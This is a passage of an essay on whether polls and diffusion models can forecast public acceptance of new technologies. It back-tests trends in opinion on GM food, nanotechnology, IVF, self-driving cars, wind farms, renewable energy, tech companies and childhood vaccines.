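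The new, looser rules apply two years after they enter into force, so Europeans have not yet seen their effects in shops. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, by Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, reports that the EU still has no similar rules for gene-edited farm animals and microorganisms.

A forecaster in 2010 could have found some support for this distinction in the polls. Gaskell's team asked people about apples made resistant to disease so that growers would need less pesticide. Among those with an opinion, 33% would encourage doing this by adding a gene from another species, such as a bacterium or an animal, and 55% by adding a gene from wild apples. *Sustainable use of CRISPR/Cas in fish aquaculture* likewise cites predictions that people will accept gene-edited products more readily, especially those without added genes.

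The food-safety surveys are consistent with that so far. About 24% of those who had heard of genome editing in 2025 counted it among their main concerns, compared with about 42% for GM ingredients. But most people had not heard of genome editing, and opinion settled against GM food years after people first heard of it.

### The United States

American farmers adopted GM crops quickly from 1996 with little public argument, and it was easy to assume that Americans had accepted the crops permanently. *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops*, a review of consumer research, reports that Europeans have generally viewed GM food more negatively than North Americans have.

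But American opinion was less settled than it seemed. In a 2014 Pew Research Center survey, 57% of adults said GM food was generally unsafe to eat and 37% said it was safe. In Pew's surveys, the share who thought GM food was worse for health than other food also rose from 39% in 2016 to 49% in 2018. That is a large change for two years, but two surveys are too few to establish a trend.

Political permission for GM crops in the United States lasted much better than public support in polls. Congress passed a law in 2016 requiring companies to disclose GM ingredients, and farmers kept planting the crops. A forecast that American acceptance would last therefore correctly predicted continued planting but was largely wrong about public opinion. Whether people buy food labeled as GM is a separate question.

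### "The next GM"

The dispute over GM food led to another kind of forecast, based on analogy instead of past readings. As nanotechnology developed in the 2000s, scientists and policymakers feared a repeat of what had happened to GM food. Companies were already using nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, in sunscreens, cosmetics and cleaning products. By 2010 scientists had the same fear about synthetic biology, which aims to build organisms with new functions from genetic parts. These warnings gave no dates or figures, so they are hard to score precisely, but a broad public backlash against either technology should have shown up in the polls.

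In 2009 Satterfield, Kandlikar and colleagues combined 22 surveys in *Anticipating the perceived risk of nanotechnologies*. People who thought the benefits of nanotechnology outweighed its risks outnumbered those who thought the opposite by three to one, but about 44% were unsure. Satterfield and colleagues concluded that opinion could still change easily. People who knew more about nanotechnology tended to be more positive, which led some observers to expect support to grow as awareness spread.

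An experiment published the same year cast doubt on that expectation. For *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues gave some American participants a short, balanced account of nanotechnology's possible benefits and risks, and gave the others no information. They also measured participants' cultural values, such as whether they preferred hierarchy or equality and whether they put individuals or the community first.

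People with different values had similar views when they were not given the information. Among those who read it, people who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom became more likely to think the benefits outweighed the risks, while people who favoured equality and community became more worried. Familiarity and support probably go together in surveys because people who already like technology are more likely to read about it. Gaskell's team raised the same possibility about synthetic biology.

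If the experiment is a good guide, extrapolating from the 2009 polls would predict very little, because most respondents did not yet know what the debate was about. The average could also stay level while two groups moved apart. But people in the experiment read the account alone and answered immediately. In real debates they would also hear from friends, newspapers and politicians, which might make the division larger or smaller.

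The wording of a survey can also affect the opinions people report on unfamiliar subjects. Until 2010 Eurobarometer asked half its sample about "biotechnology" and the other half about "genetic engineering". In 2005 optimism about "biotechnology" was 8 points higher than about "genetic engineering" across the EU, and over 20 points higher in Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Finland and Austria. In 2010 the survey used both terms in one question, which may account for some of the fall in the optimism index that year.

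The nanotechnology figures show a larger effect. In 2005, interviewers introduced the subject with examples such as turning seawater into drinking water and devices for surgery, and 55% of people wanted to encourage it. In 2010, the introduction described cosmetics, suntan oils and cleaning fluids, and added that some scientists worried about harm to the body and the environment. Of those with an opinion, 61% were in favour, but so many people had no opinion that this was only about 38% of everyone asked. A forecaster who compared 55% with 38% would see a 17-point fall. Answers to the optimism question, which had no such introduction, changed much less.

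### Why the backlash did not come

On the optimism question, 40% of Europeans were hopeful about nanotechnology in 2005 and 41% in 2010. The share expecting harm rose from 5% to 10%, but optimists still outnumbered pessimists by four to one in 2010. In the food-safety surveys, only 5% of people counted nanotechnology in food among their main concerns in 2022, and 6% in 2025.

Many people had no occasion to object. Despite five years of research and new products, the share of Europeans who had heard of nanotechnology was 44% in 2005 and 45% in 2010. People put on sunscreen without thinking about the size of its particles. In 2010, 83% had never heard of synthetic biology. After interviewers described it, 39% approved, almost all on condition of strict laws, 38% disapproved except perhaps in special circumstances, and 23% didn't know. The even split mostly reflects first reactions to a one-paragraph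 description, and neither a backlash nor acceptance followed from it.

Researchers studied public acceptance of nanotechnology before much of the public knew about it. Gupta and colleagues found 16 papers on it, all from 2006 to 2008. They found 104 on genetic modification, the first from 1994, the year the first GM food went on sale. They thought it was too early to tell whether the nanotechnology research would contribute much.

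Low awareness can't be the whole explanation, because opinions of GM food did not spread to other new technologies even among people who knew about them. In 2010, 64% of Europeans approved of gene therapy and 72% supported fuels made from crops, despite public arguments that such fuels raise food prices and destroy forests. Gaskell's team concluded in 2005 that views of GM food had not affected opinions of nanotechnology or other biotechnology.

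The forecasters compared nanotechnology to genetic modification because of features that stood out to scientists. Both were new, complicated and hidden inside everyday products. The 2010 survey allows a rough test of whether the public saw the same likeness, because interviewers put the same ten statements to people about nanotechnology, GM food and the cloning of farm animals. On average, people saw GM food as unsafe, unnatural and without benefit. They saw nanotechnology as slightly beneficial, somewhat unsafe and not especially worrying. In all three cases, belief that a technology was safe best predicted support for it.

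Public opinion on animal cloning was much closer to opinion on GM food. Only 18% supported cloning, people objected to it for the same reasons, and countries with more support for GM food tended to have more support for cloning (a correlation of 0.65). The analogy with GM food therefore worked for cloning, which also alters what people eat, but not for a face cream. To predict how people would receive a new technology, forecasters would have done better to consider whether it shared the features people disliked in the old one than whether it was as new and complicated.

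The warnings may also have helped to prevent the backlash they predicted. Scientists who had watched the GM dispute began to study the ethics of nanotechnology early, regulators took an interest, and the European Parliament called for a ban on nanoparticles in food. If such caution kept unpopular products off the market, the forecast could have been sound at the time and still have proved wrong. Nobody can know what would have happened without the warnings. Cloned meat gives this idea a little support, since the public opposed it and Parliament voted for a ban before cloned products had any real place in European shops.

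## Does acceptance follow an S-curve as people get used to a technology?

Many scientists wrongly expected opposition to GM food to fade once people were used to it. The idea came from research on how new products spread, where the S-curve does fit well.

### Diffusion models

The sociologist Everett Rogers set out the standard account in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962). He divided people into innovators (the first 2.5% to adopt something new), early adopters (the next 13.5%), an early majority (34%), a late majority (34%) and laggards (16%). If adoption dates follow a bell curve, the running total of adopters is an S-curve. The percentages aren't evidence for that shape, because Rogers assumed a bell curve and got them by cutting it at whole standard deviations from the average adoption date.

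In 1969 Frank Bass, a marketing researcher, offered a reason for the shape. In his model, people start using a product either on their own initiative or because others already use it:

new users this year = (p + q × N/M) × (M − N)

N is the number of users so far, and M is the ceiling, the number who will ever use the product. A non-user's chance of starting this year is p when nobody has the product, and it rises towards p + q as N approaches M. If p is zero and a few people already have the product, N follows a logistic curve.

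Suppose 60% of the population will eventually use a product, p is 0.03 and q is 0.4. In the first year, 3% of these eventual users start, which is 1.8% of the population. In the second year, the chance of starting rises to 0.03 + 0.4 × 1.8/60 = 0.042, so 4.2% of the remaining 58.2 points start, adding another 2.4 points. The yearly gain peaks at 6.9 points in year 8, then shrinks as fewer eventual users are left to start. The table compares this run with one that has a ceiling of 100%, p of 0.018 and q of 0.36.

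| Share of population using the product (%) | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 8 | Year 10 | Year 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling 60% | 1.8 | 7.5 | 16.9 | 36.7 | 48.5 | 59.1 |
| Ceiling 100% | 1.8 | 7.4 | 16.8 | 40.1 | 59.7 | 92.8 |

The two runs stay within 0.2 points of each other for five years but are 34 points apart by year 15. The ceiling is as hard to fit here as in a plain logistic curve, because a low ceiling with strong influence from existing users produces almost the same early figures as a high ceiling with weaker influence. The data can distinguish them only when growth starts to slow, about halfway to the ceiling.

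The Rogers and Bass models both describe how use of a technology spreads. Rogers treated attitudes as a separate, earlier step, in which people hear about an innovation and form a view of it before deciding whether to adopt it. Bass's equation doesn't include attitudes and is a poor model of them. Approval, unlike use, can start well above zero, because people will give pollsters a view of something they have never seen. The equation also never produces a negative number of new users, so fitting its curve to approval assumes that approval cannot fall.

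### The familiarity argument

A forecaster who predicts approval from use has to assume that contact with a technology makes people like it more. Some psychological research supports this. Robert Zajonc showed in 1968 that people rate unfamiliar words, symbols and faces more favourably the more often they have seen them. But his material was harmless and mostly meaningless, and later experiments found that repetition can fail to increase liking, or even reduce it, when people dislike something from the start.

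According to Automotive Fleet, the American motorists' association AAA found in 2016 that drivers whose cars had semi-autonomous features were 75% more likely to trust the technology than drivers without them, and suggested that gradual experience could ease fear of self-driving cars. After AAA's 2025 survey, a spokesman for AAA Idaho said that some fears "may quickly subside" with personal experience. But drivers who already trust automation are more likely to buy cars that have it, so the 2016 comparison doesn't show that experience created the trust.

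### In-vitro fertilisation

In-vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, is the usual example of a technology that people feared at first and later accepted. An essay in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, suggests that fear of the gene-editing tool CRISPR could fade in the same way.

In 1969, when IVF was still experimental, a Harris poll found that a majority of Americans thought it was against God's will. The first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born in England in July 1978. Days later, Gallup interviewed 2,684 Americans and found that 60% favoured the procedure, 28% opposed it and 53% would use it themselves if they could not otherwise have a child (Kiefer 2003, *Gallup Brain*). In May 2024, Gallup found that 82% considered IVF morally acceptable and 10% morally wrong (*Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos*).

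These three questions are worded differently, so their results do not form a single series. The 1969 wording invited a religious judgement, while the 1978 wording reminded people that IVF would let childless couples have a baby. If we ignore the difference between the last two questions, approval rose by 22 points in 46 years, or about half a point a year. That is slow enough that cohort replacement could account for all of it. Most Americans already approved when only one IVF baby had been born, so experience of the treatment cannot have won them over.

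*Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* (Kovacs, Morgan and colleagues, 2003) collected 14 national Australian polls that asked about IVF for infertile married couples, each with about 1,000 people. Approval was 77% in July 1981 and fell 8 points within a year, which Kovacs and colleagues link to publicity about discarded embryos. It averaged 74.8% in the polls from July 1982 to January 1997 and reached 86% in 2001, a net rise of 9 points in twenty years, or just under half a point a year.

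A no-change forecast made in 1981 would have been 2 points above the average for the next fifteen years and 9 points too low in 2001. If Australian opinion ever went through the steep middle of an S-curve, it did so before the first poll, which was taken when the country had only just had its first IVF births. The later rise could be the flat top of an S-curve or a slow straight line, and the readings are too close together to tell which.

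The other questions in those polls fit the familiarity argument less well. In 1982, 45% approved of couples donating spare embryos, 30% disapproved and 25% were undecided. By 1993, approval had risen to 65%, disapproval was unchanged and only 5% were undecided. On surrogacy, where another woman carries the couple's baby, 32% approved in 1982, 44% disapproved and 24% were undecided. In 1993 the pollsters asked separately about paid and unpaid surrogacy. Unpaid surrogacy had 53% approval, but only 30% approved of paid surrogacy and 59% disapproved. Eleven years of public discussion helped people make up their minds, but it did not move them all towards approval.

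Australians' approval of donor sperm for lesbian women rose from 7% in 1993 to 31% in 2000. That is 3.4 points a year, more than seven times as fast as approval of IVF for married couples rose. The medical technique hadn't changed, so the most likely explanation is that attitudes toward lesbians were changing.

### Self-driving cars

AAA has asked American drivers since 2016 whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. The figures come from Automotive Fleet, Fortune (2017), Korosec's *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (2018), Insurance Journal (2019), AAA's *Consumer Sentiment on Automated Vehicles* (2020), Albany CEO's *AAA* (2021), Motor1's *Majority of Drivers Are Afraid of Autonomous Cars, Study Says* (2024) and InsideEVs. The 2020 figure for fear is the share left after subtracting drivers who trusted the cars and drivers who were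 unsure.

| Survey | Afraid (%) | Would trust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2016 | 75 | |
| Early 2017 | 78 | |
| December 2017 | 63 | |
| Spring 2018 | 73 | |
| Early 2019 | 71 | |
| 2020 (new method) | 60 | 12 |
| 2021 | 54 | 14 |
| 2022 | 55 | 15 |
| 2023 | 68 | 9 |
| 2024 | 66 | 9 |
| 2025 | 61 | 13 |

In January 2018, AAA's December survey looked like the start of a long decline in fear of self-driving cars. *A Majority of U.S. Drivers Still Don't Trust Self-Driving Cars* (Korosec, 2018) reported that fears were "beginning to wane" and that 20 million more drivers would trust a self-driving vehicle than a year earlier. In March, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and fear was 10 points higher in AAA's next survey.

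The back-test uses the three readings up to December 2017, which span 1.9 years. Fear fell by an average of 6.3 points a year over that time.

| Forecast for | Actual | No change | Straight line | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2018 | 73 | 63 (−10) | 60.9 (−12.1) | 60.7 (−12.3) |
| Early 2019 | 71 | 63 (−8) | 56.1 (−14.9) | 55.1 (−15.9) |
| Early 2025 | 61 | 63 (+2) | 18.2 (−42.8) | 17.0 (−44.0) |

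AAA warned that its results from 2020 on are not directly comparable with earlier ones, because it had moved to a mostly online panel. The drop from 71% to 60% in 2020 may come from this change, but a change of method is unlikely to explain a miss of more than 40 points.

The crash is the obvious explanation for the failure in 2018, and the timing fits, but the 63% reading may have come from an unusual sample. The other four readings before 2020 lie between 71% and 78%. If the 63% was unusual, fear had hardly fallen before the crash, and there was less of a decline for the crash to reverse.

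A new forecast using only readings from the new method would also have been wrong. Fear fell from 60% in 2020 to 55% in 2022, and a line through those readings gives 52.5% for 2023, but the actual figure was 68%. That 13-point jump from 2022 is more than twice what sampling error could produce in polls of this size. After a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street in October 2023, the next reading was 2 points lower, whereas fear rose sharply after another notorious accident.

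The share of drivers who want carmakers to concentrate on self-driving cars has moved more steadily. It fell from 22% in 2021 to 18% in 2022, and Puma reports 13% for 2025 in *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*.

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) covers a longer run of identical questions, from yearly surveys of about 2,000 people. Comfort with fully automated taxis, buses and private cars fell over the period, while robotaxi services were opening to the public in several cities. Most newer cars now have systems that steer and control speed while the driver stays in charge, and trust in these systems rose. The rise in trust fits the familiarity argument for systems people already use, but it did not carry over to cars that drive themselves.

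The Foundation's researchers also identified 316 drivers who had said, in 2019 or 2020 and again in 2024 or 2025, which level of automation they would be most comfortable owning. From the published figures, about 35% chose a lower level the second time, 23% chose a higher one, and the rest chose the same level. Many who began at either extreme moved towards the middle, as they would if some answers were close to random. Random answers alone don't explain why more drivers moved down than up, though the 316 are not a representative sample.

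An index of comfort with self-driving vehicles from JD Power, a consumer research company, also shows little warming. It stood at 37 out of 100 in 2023 and 39 in both 2024 and 2026. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) reports that the share of consumers who could correctly identify full automation rose from 43% to 58% between 2024 and 2026, so people were learning about the technology without becoming more comfortable with it. But in October 2026, Broderick wrote in *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* that Americans may be warming up to self-driving cars, much as AAA's December 2017 poll had seemed to show.

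### Do riders become more favourable?

People who have ridden in a driverless car are far more comfortable with riding in one. In *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, Bishop (2026) reports a Pew survey in which 40% of riders and 5% of non-riders said they would be extremely or very comfortable doing so. Among all respondents, 71% were not too or not at all comfortable. Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, surveyed 8,567 adults in February and March 2026 and also counted those who were "somewhat comfortable". By that measure, 72% of riders and 21% of non-riders would be comfortable riding alone.

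Both surveys compare riders with non-riders at a single point in time. Among Batur and Pendyala's respondents, 18.1% of those with a graduate degree had ridden, compared with 3.1% of those with some college or an associate degree, and men were more than twice as likely as women to have ridden. Men and graduates are also more comfortable with the cars in general, so some of the gap between riders and non-riders must have existed before anyone took a ride. Measuring how much would require interviewing the same people before and after their first ride.

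Riding also seems to affect only some attitudes. Riders were about three times as likely as non-riders to trust AI-run transport and to support public funding for it. But they were just as likely as non-riders to want manual control in an emergency and to want the community to have a say in how transport uses AI.

Living near a robotaxi service has not made most people try it. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) describes a survey of 1,280 people in Los Angeles County, where Waymo runs robotaxis. Only 5% had recently used one, and most doubted that they were safe.

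### Wind farms and the U-curve

Approval of a wind farm among its neighbours is supposed to follow a U-curve rather than an S-curve. It starts high, falls when a developer announces a project and recovers once the turbines are running. The idea goes back to work by the Dutch social scientist Maarten Wolsink.

Wolsink (1989), in *Attitudes and Expectancies about Wind Turbines and Wind Farms*, combined 1,587 responses from Dutch surveys. In one survey, interviewers questioned people near the planned site of a large turbine at Medemblik in May 1985, and many of them again in June 1986, after the turbine had been running for several months. Their attitude to wind power had improved considerably, while that of comparison groups elsewhere had not changed. Across all the surveys, attitudes were worse in places with a planned project than in places with none, and better where turbines already stood.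 Wolsink concluded that the improvement at Medemblik was a recovery from an earlier fall.

The evidence for that fall is weaker than the evidence for the recovery. Residents of Medemblik already knew about the plan when interviewers first arrived, so nobody measured their opinion before it. The left side of the U comes from comparing different places, and Herbayum was the only planned project among them that was a wind farm rather than a single turbine. Whether a project was a farm or a single turbine made more difference to attitudes than whether it was planned or built.

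The right side of the curve has problems too. Developers may drop projects where opposition is strongest, which would leave fewer of the most hostile communities among those with working turbines. People also move in after construction, and Russell and Firestone (2021) point out that these newcomers have a different relationship with a wind project because they chose to live near it. Both effects would make opinion look more favorable after construction even if nobody had changed their mind.

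Later research supports part of the curve. Dyke and Wilson (2016), in *Pre- and post-installation community perceptions of wind farm projects*, interviewed people around a wind farm in Cornwall before and after it began operating. They found that the community as a whole had got used to the turbines, although some people were negative at both stages. *Do concerns about wind farms blow over with time?* (2024) reports a survey of 1,109 people living within 10 km of an Irish wind farm. Experience of wind farms clearly affected whether people would accept more of them, and concern mattered most within 2 km and early in planning.

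But acceptance does not always recover. In Michigan, researchers surveyed the same 520 landowners twice after a nearby wind project had started running, and found that their attitudes followed two separate paths. Which path people followed depended mainly on whether they thought the planning process had been fair, and less on whether the project paid them. A forecast that every community would come to accept its project would have been wrong about one of these groups.

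The timing of the decline matters more to developers than the shape of the curve, because officials decide on permits during planning, when local support is supposed to be at its lowest. Extrapolating the decline would exaggerate long-term opposition, but a forecast that approval will eventually return doesn't help a project that fails to get its permit. Wolsink also observed that most people start thinking about wind power only when someone plans a turbine near them, so polls taken before the announcement, including national polls on wind and solar power, are a poor starting point for a local forecast.

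### When approval follows use

Approval seems most likely to rise with use when users bear the risk themselves and the people around them bear little. IVF fits this, as do the driver-assistance systems that people have come to trust. Self-driving cars, by contrast, expose everyone on the road to risk. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, only 22% were comfortable walking or cycling near one. JD Power found that people are fairly comfortable with self-driving trucks carrying goods (46 points on its scale), but only 16% would be comfortable sharing the road with one. Neighbours of a wind farm likewise live with it whether or not they wanted it. These cases are too few to prove a rule, and voluntary use isn't enough, since chatbot use has grown alongside concern about AI.

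When the rule is in doubt, a forecaster who trusts an S-curve for use can still turn it into a range for approval. If a share u of the population uses the technology, a is approval among users and b is approval among non-users, then:

average approval = u × a + (1 − u) × b

In Batur and Pendyala's figures, 7% of Americans have ridden (u), and 72% of riders (a) and 21% of non-riders (b) are comfortable. The average is about 25%, which matches their survey. Suppose ridership grows to 30%. If riding causes the whole gap between riders and non-riders, the average rises to 36%. If the gap exists only because enthusiasts ride first, the average stays at 25%, because the new riders keep their existing opinions. Even if riding causes the whole gap, 57% of Americans would have to ride before half were comfortable.

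The calculation also assumes that non-riders' opinions stay the same. They may not, since comfort with robotaxis fell in the AAA Foundation's surveys while the first services were opening. If non-riders keep losing confidence, use can rise along an S-curve while average approval falls.

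## Can a reversal be seen coming?

The largest misses in the back-tests so far came from trends that reversed. To predict when a trend will reverse, a forecaster needs a theory of what makes opinion reverse or an early sign that it is about to. American opinion of solar and wind power, technology companies and childhood vaccines all fell sharply at some point after 2015. The usual explanations are party politics for solar and wind power, a build-up of complaints for technology companies and a loss of trust in institutions for vaccines.

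### Party cues and renewable energy

Since 2011 Gallup has asked Americans whether the country should emphasise producing more oil, gas and coal or developing alternative energy such as wind and solar power. The share choosing alternative energy was 66% in 2011, 59% in 2012 and 2013, 64% in 2014, 73% in 2016, 71% in 2017 and 73% in 2018. It then fell to 59% in 2023 and 56% in 2025.

The back-test uses the seven readings up to 2018, when support had risen by an average of 1 point a year.

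| Forecast for | Actual | No change | Straight line | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 59 | 73 (+14) | 78 (+19) | 77.4 (+18.4) |
| 2025 | 56 | 73 (+17) | 80 (+24) | 79.0 (+23.0) |

The average of the seven readings, 66%, would have been a better forecast, but it would still have been 7 points too high in 2023 and 10 points too high in 2025. Gallup asked only about 500 people the question in most years, with a margin of error of 6 points, but sampling error can't explain a 17-point fall.

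Most of the recent decline in Americans' support for prioritizing renewable energy came from Republicans. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who would put renewable energy ahead of fossil fuels fell from 79% in 2020 to 57% in 2026. Among Republicans and people who lean Republican, it fell from 65% to 28%. If they make up a little under half of adults, their shift accounts for about 17 of the 22 points.

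A party cue can have this effect because few people study energy policy, but most know which politicians are on their side. Once those politicians take a position, people can form an opinion by adopting it. The other party's leaders can also supply the cue, since Republicans who see Democrats promoting wind power may conclude that it isn't a Republican cause.

Republican support for renewable energy fell around the time the presidency changed parties. In 2020, at the end of Donald Trump's first term, 84% of Republicans favoured more solar power and 75% favoured more wind power. By April 2021, three months after Joe Biden took office, support had fallen to 73% for solar and 62% for wind, while about nine in ten Democrats still supported both, according to Pew Research Center's *Majorities in U.S. favor more wind, solar power* (2021). A Yale and George Mason University poll found a similar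 decline a month earlier, as Texas Climate News' *two national polls find declining republican support for renewable energy* (2021) reported. By 2025, Republican support had fallen to 61% for solar and 48% for wind.

Kenneth Gillingham, a Yale economist quoted in Floodlight's *Support for renewables shrinks as fossil fuel interest grows*, attributes the decline in support to a successful effort to tie renewable energy to the culture war, which could make Republicans who support it seem disloyal to Trump. The share of Republicans who rate solar power as environmentally better than most alternatives has also dropped by 14 points in five years, although solar panels have not become more polluting.

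Fuel prices are a rival explanation. When support for alternative energy peaked in 2016, Gallup noted that it had been lowest when petrol prices were high (59% at $3.74 a gallon) and highest when they were low (73% at $1.87). A line fitted to the five readings Gallup had at the time predicts 56% support only at about $4.30 a gallon, well above any price in the series. Worry about energy costs also eased between 2023 and 2025, so support should have recovered if prices were the main cause.

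The fall could also be a thermostatic response to Biden's spending on renewables. If so, support should have begun to rise once Trump returned and cut the subsidies, but in Pew's surveys it fell from 60% in 2025 to 57% in 2026. One year is a short test, though, and petrol prices were climbing in March 2026 because of the conflict with Iran.

Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) reports new lows on a separate question, with 66% of Americans wanting more emphasis on solar power and 55% on wind. Among Democrats and Democratic leaners, 87% want more emphasis on solar and 81% on wind, compared with 38% and 22% among Republicans and Republican leaners. Generational change would have been a poor guide to these results. In Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Views on Energy at the Start of Trump’s Second Term* (2025), Republicans under 30 still favored renewables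 more than older Republicans did, but the share who prioritized renewables had fallen 16 points in a year, to 51%.

### Technology companies and accumulated complaints

Pew also asks whether various institutions have a positive or negative effect on the way things are going in the country. Pew Research Center (2010) found that 73% of men and 63% of women, or about 68% overall, called technology companies' effect positive. The figure was 71% in 2015. By 2019 it had fallen to 50%, and the share who called the effect negative had risen from 17% to 33%, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have become much less positive about tech companies’ impact* (2019). A no-change forecast made in 2010 would have been 3 points too low for 2015, and one made in 2015 would have been 21 points too high for 2019.

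A party cue explains less here because positive views fell in both parties. The share of Republicans with positive views fell from 72% to 44% (UPI, 2019). The Democratic share must have started near 70%, since the national figure was 71%, and it fell to 54%.

The usual explanation is that grievances accumulate. Any one scandal or annoyance may be too small to change what people think of an industry whose products they use every day, but they remember some of them and eventually become less ready to give a favourable answer. UPI mentions Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained the data of millions of Facebook users without their consent. In 2018, 55% of Americans told Pew that technology companies had too much power, and 72% thought it likely that social media sites censored political views they disliked. Conservatives and liberals could have had different complaints and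 still given the same answer.

This is plausible but hard to use in a forecast, because it doesn't specify how much grievance is enough. If complaints had been building for years, opinion might have started to decline by 2015, but it was slightly better than in 2010. The 2015 and 2019 readings also fit a steady decline as well as a sudden drop in 2018, when the Cambridge Analytica story broke. The answers on power and censorship date from that same year, so they can't show whether the complaints came before opinion turned.

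### Childhood vaccines and trust

The share of Americans who told Gallup that it was extremely important for parents to have their children vaccinated fell from 64% in 2001 to 40% in 2024. The table combines the full results in Gallup's 2024 tables with the party figures that Gallup published after its 2019 survey.

| Share of Americans (%) | 2001 | 2015 | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely important | 64 | 54 | 58 | 40 |
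| Extremely or very important | 94 | 84 | 84 | 69 |
| Same, Republicans | 93 | 82 | 79 | 54 |
| Same, Democrats | 97 | 88 | 92 | 94 |
| Heard a great deal or fair amount about disadvantages | 39 | 73 | 79 | 63 |

In October 2026, 72% of respondents called vaccination extremely or very important, according to *Vaccine Hesitancy Drops, but Remains High Due to GOP Anti-Vaxxers* (Walker, 2026). That is a 3-point rise, which is within sampling error. Gallup's own report, *Perceived Importance of Childhood Vaccines Edges Up* (Brenan, 2026), adds that attitudes remain less favourable than in earlier decades, especially among Republicans. Walker reports that the share of Republicans choosing either of the top two answers fell from 52% in 2019 to 27%, but Gallup put that share at 79% in 2019, so both of Walker's figures must count only "extremely important". By that measure, Republican opinion has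 hardly changed since 2024, when the figure was 28%.

Vaccines depend on trust more than most products do. Parents can't check whether a vaccine is safe, so they rely on doctors and public agencies. If they stop trusting the agencies, they have less reason to trust the vaccine. The pandemic put many Americans at odds with public health officials, and the decline after 2019 is consistent with this explanation.

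Later events fit it less well. *One Year In* (2026), from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, reports that trust in health recommendations from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, dropped from 77% in spring 2025 to 50% a year later. *Poll* (2026), from the health research organisation KFF, put trust in the agency's vaccine information at 47%. Support for childhood vaccination did not fall with it. Trust fell most among Democrats, from 88% in September 2023 to 55% in early 2026, according to CIDRAP's *Trust in CDC near pandemic-era low after vaccine schedule changes*, but 93% of them still reject the idea that vaccines are more dangerous than the diseases they prevent.

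The likely reason is that the agency had changed its position. Under new leaders it cut the number of vaccines it recommends for all children, and 68% of respondents in the Harvard poll said the leaders' personal beliefs had too much influence on federal health recommendations. Falling trust in an institution probably lowers support for a technology only while the institution endorses it. A forecaster who extended the trust figures without asking what people distrusted would have predicted another collapse.

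The date of the turn is also uncertain. Gallup did not ask this question between December 2019 and July 2024, which covers the entire Covid vaccination campaign. In the Harvard poll, the share who call childhood vaccines "very safe" rose from 54% in 2019 to 70% in 2022, then fell to 63% in 2025 and 57% in 2026. A line through the first two readings gives 86% for 2025, 23 points too high. In Gallup's polls, however, the share who thought vaccines more dangerous than the diseases they prevent rose from 11% in 2019 to 20% in 2024. Safety and importance are separate questions, but forecasters would have reached quite different conclusions about the pandemic depending on which of the two series they had.

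### Mazur's hypothesis

Allan Mazur, an American sociologist, proposed in the early 1980s that opposition to a disputed technology rises and falls with the amount of news coverage, which matters more than the tone. He reasoned that people who see experts disagree choose the cautious side, which usually means doing without the technology. Even an article that gives equal space to a supporter and a critic would therefore reduce support. His cases included water fluoridation and nuclear power. Opposition to nuclear power rose with the coverage of Three Mile Island, eased when coverage declined, and rose again when the accident returned to the news later that year.

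GM food in Britain was a cleaner test of the idea. Lynn Frewer and two colleagues surveyed people before, during and after the burst of newspaper stories in 1999. Concern about risk went up with the coverage and came down afterwards, as Mazur would have predicted, but belief in the benefits fell and was still low a year later.

The vaccine figures are a rougher test. From 2001 to 2015, the share of Americans who had heard at least a fair amount about the disadvantages of vaccination rose by 34 points, and the share calling vaccination extremely important fell by 10. That fits Mazur's account. But support fell most from 2019 to 2024, when people reported hearing less about the disadvantages (down 16 points) and about as much as before about the advantages. What people remember hearing is only an indirect measure of what the media published, and a single argument on social media may influence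 people more than many newspaper articles.

Mazur's reasoning implies that a balanced account of a technology should make most readers more cautious. Kahan, Braman and colleagues tested this more directly in a nanotechnology experiment, but their balanced account divided readers according to their values.

Climate change is harder to reconcile with Mazur's hypothesis. By 2010 American newspapers were carrying about five times as much on the subject as a decade earlier, yet public concern about warming had fallen since 2008. If coverage pushes people towards caution, concern should have risen. A defender of Mazur could reply that much of the coverage was about a costly climate bill, which people turned against. But the hypothesis is of little use to forecasters if they have to see the result before deciding which side was the cautious one.

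Even if Mazur is right, a forecaster would have to predict the coverage, which depends on accidents, campaigns and what else is in the news. The effect should also fade when the coverage does, so the hypothesis mostly predicts temporary dips. It doesn't explain a fall like the one in Republican support for wind power, which has lasted more than five years.

### Four possible warning signs

A warning sign helps only if it is rarer when no turn follows. Smith's count suggests that roughly a third of long trends reverse. Suppose a sign appears before 60% of the trends that turn and 40% of those that don't. Seeing it raises the chance of a turn only from 33% to 43%. (The 60% and 40% are invented.)

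**The party gap widened while the total stayed flat** before one of the three falls. From 2015 to 2019, the share of Americans calling vaccination extremely or very important stayed at 84%, but the gap between Democrats and Republicans grew from 6 points to 13. Gallup described attitudes as fairly flat by party, which was reasonable because, with about 300 people from each party in a poll, sampling error alone could change the gap by 8 points.

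In 2015 there was no party gap in views of technology companies. The gap on alternative energy had been narrowing, since Republican support rose by 8 points between 2014 and 2016 and Democratic support by 5. Pew found in 2021 that the party gaps on solar and wind were the widest since it began asking in 2016, but by then overall support for each had already dropped by 6 points. The gaps were still informative about later support, which fell by another 7 points for solar and 9 for wind over the following four years.

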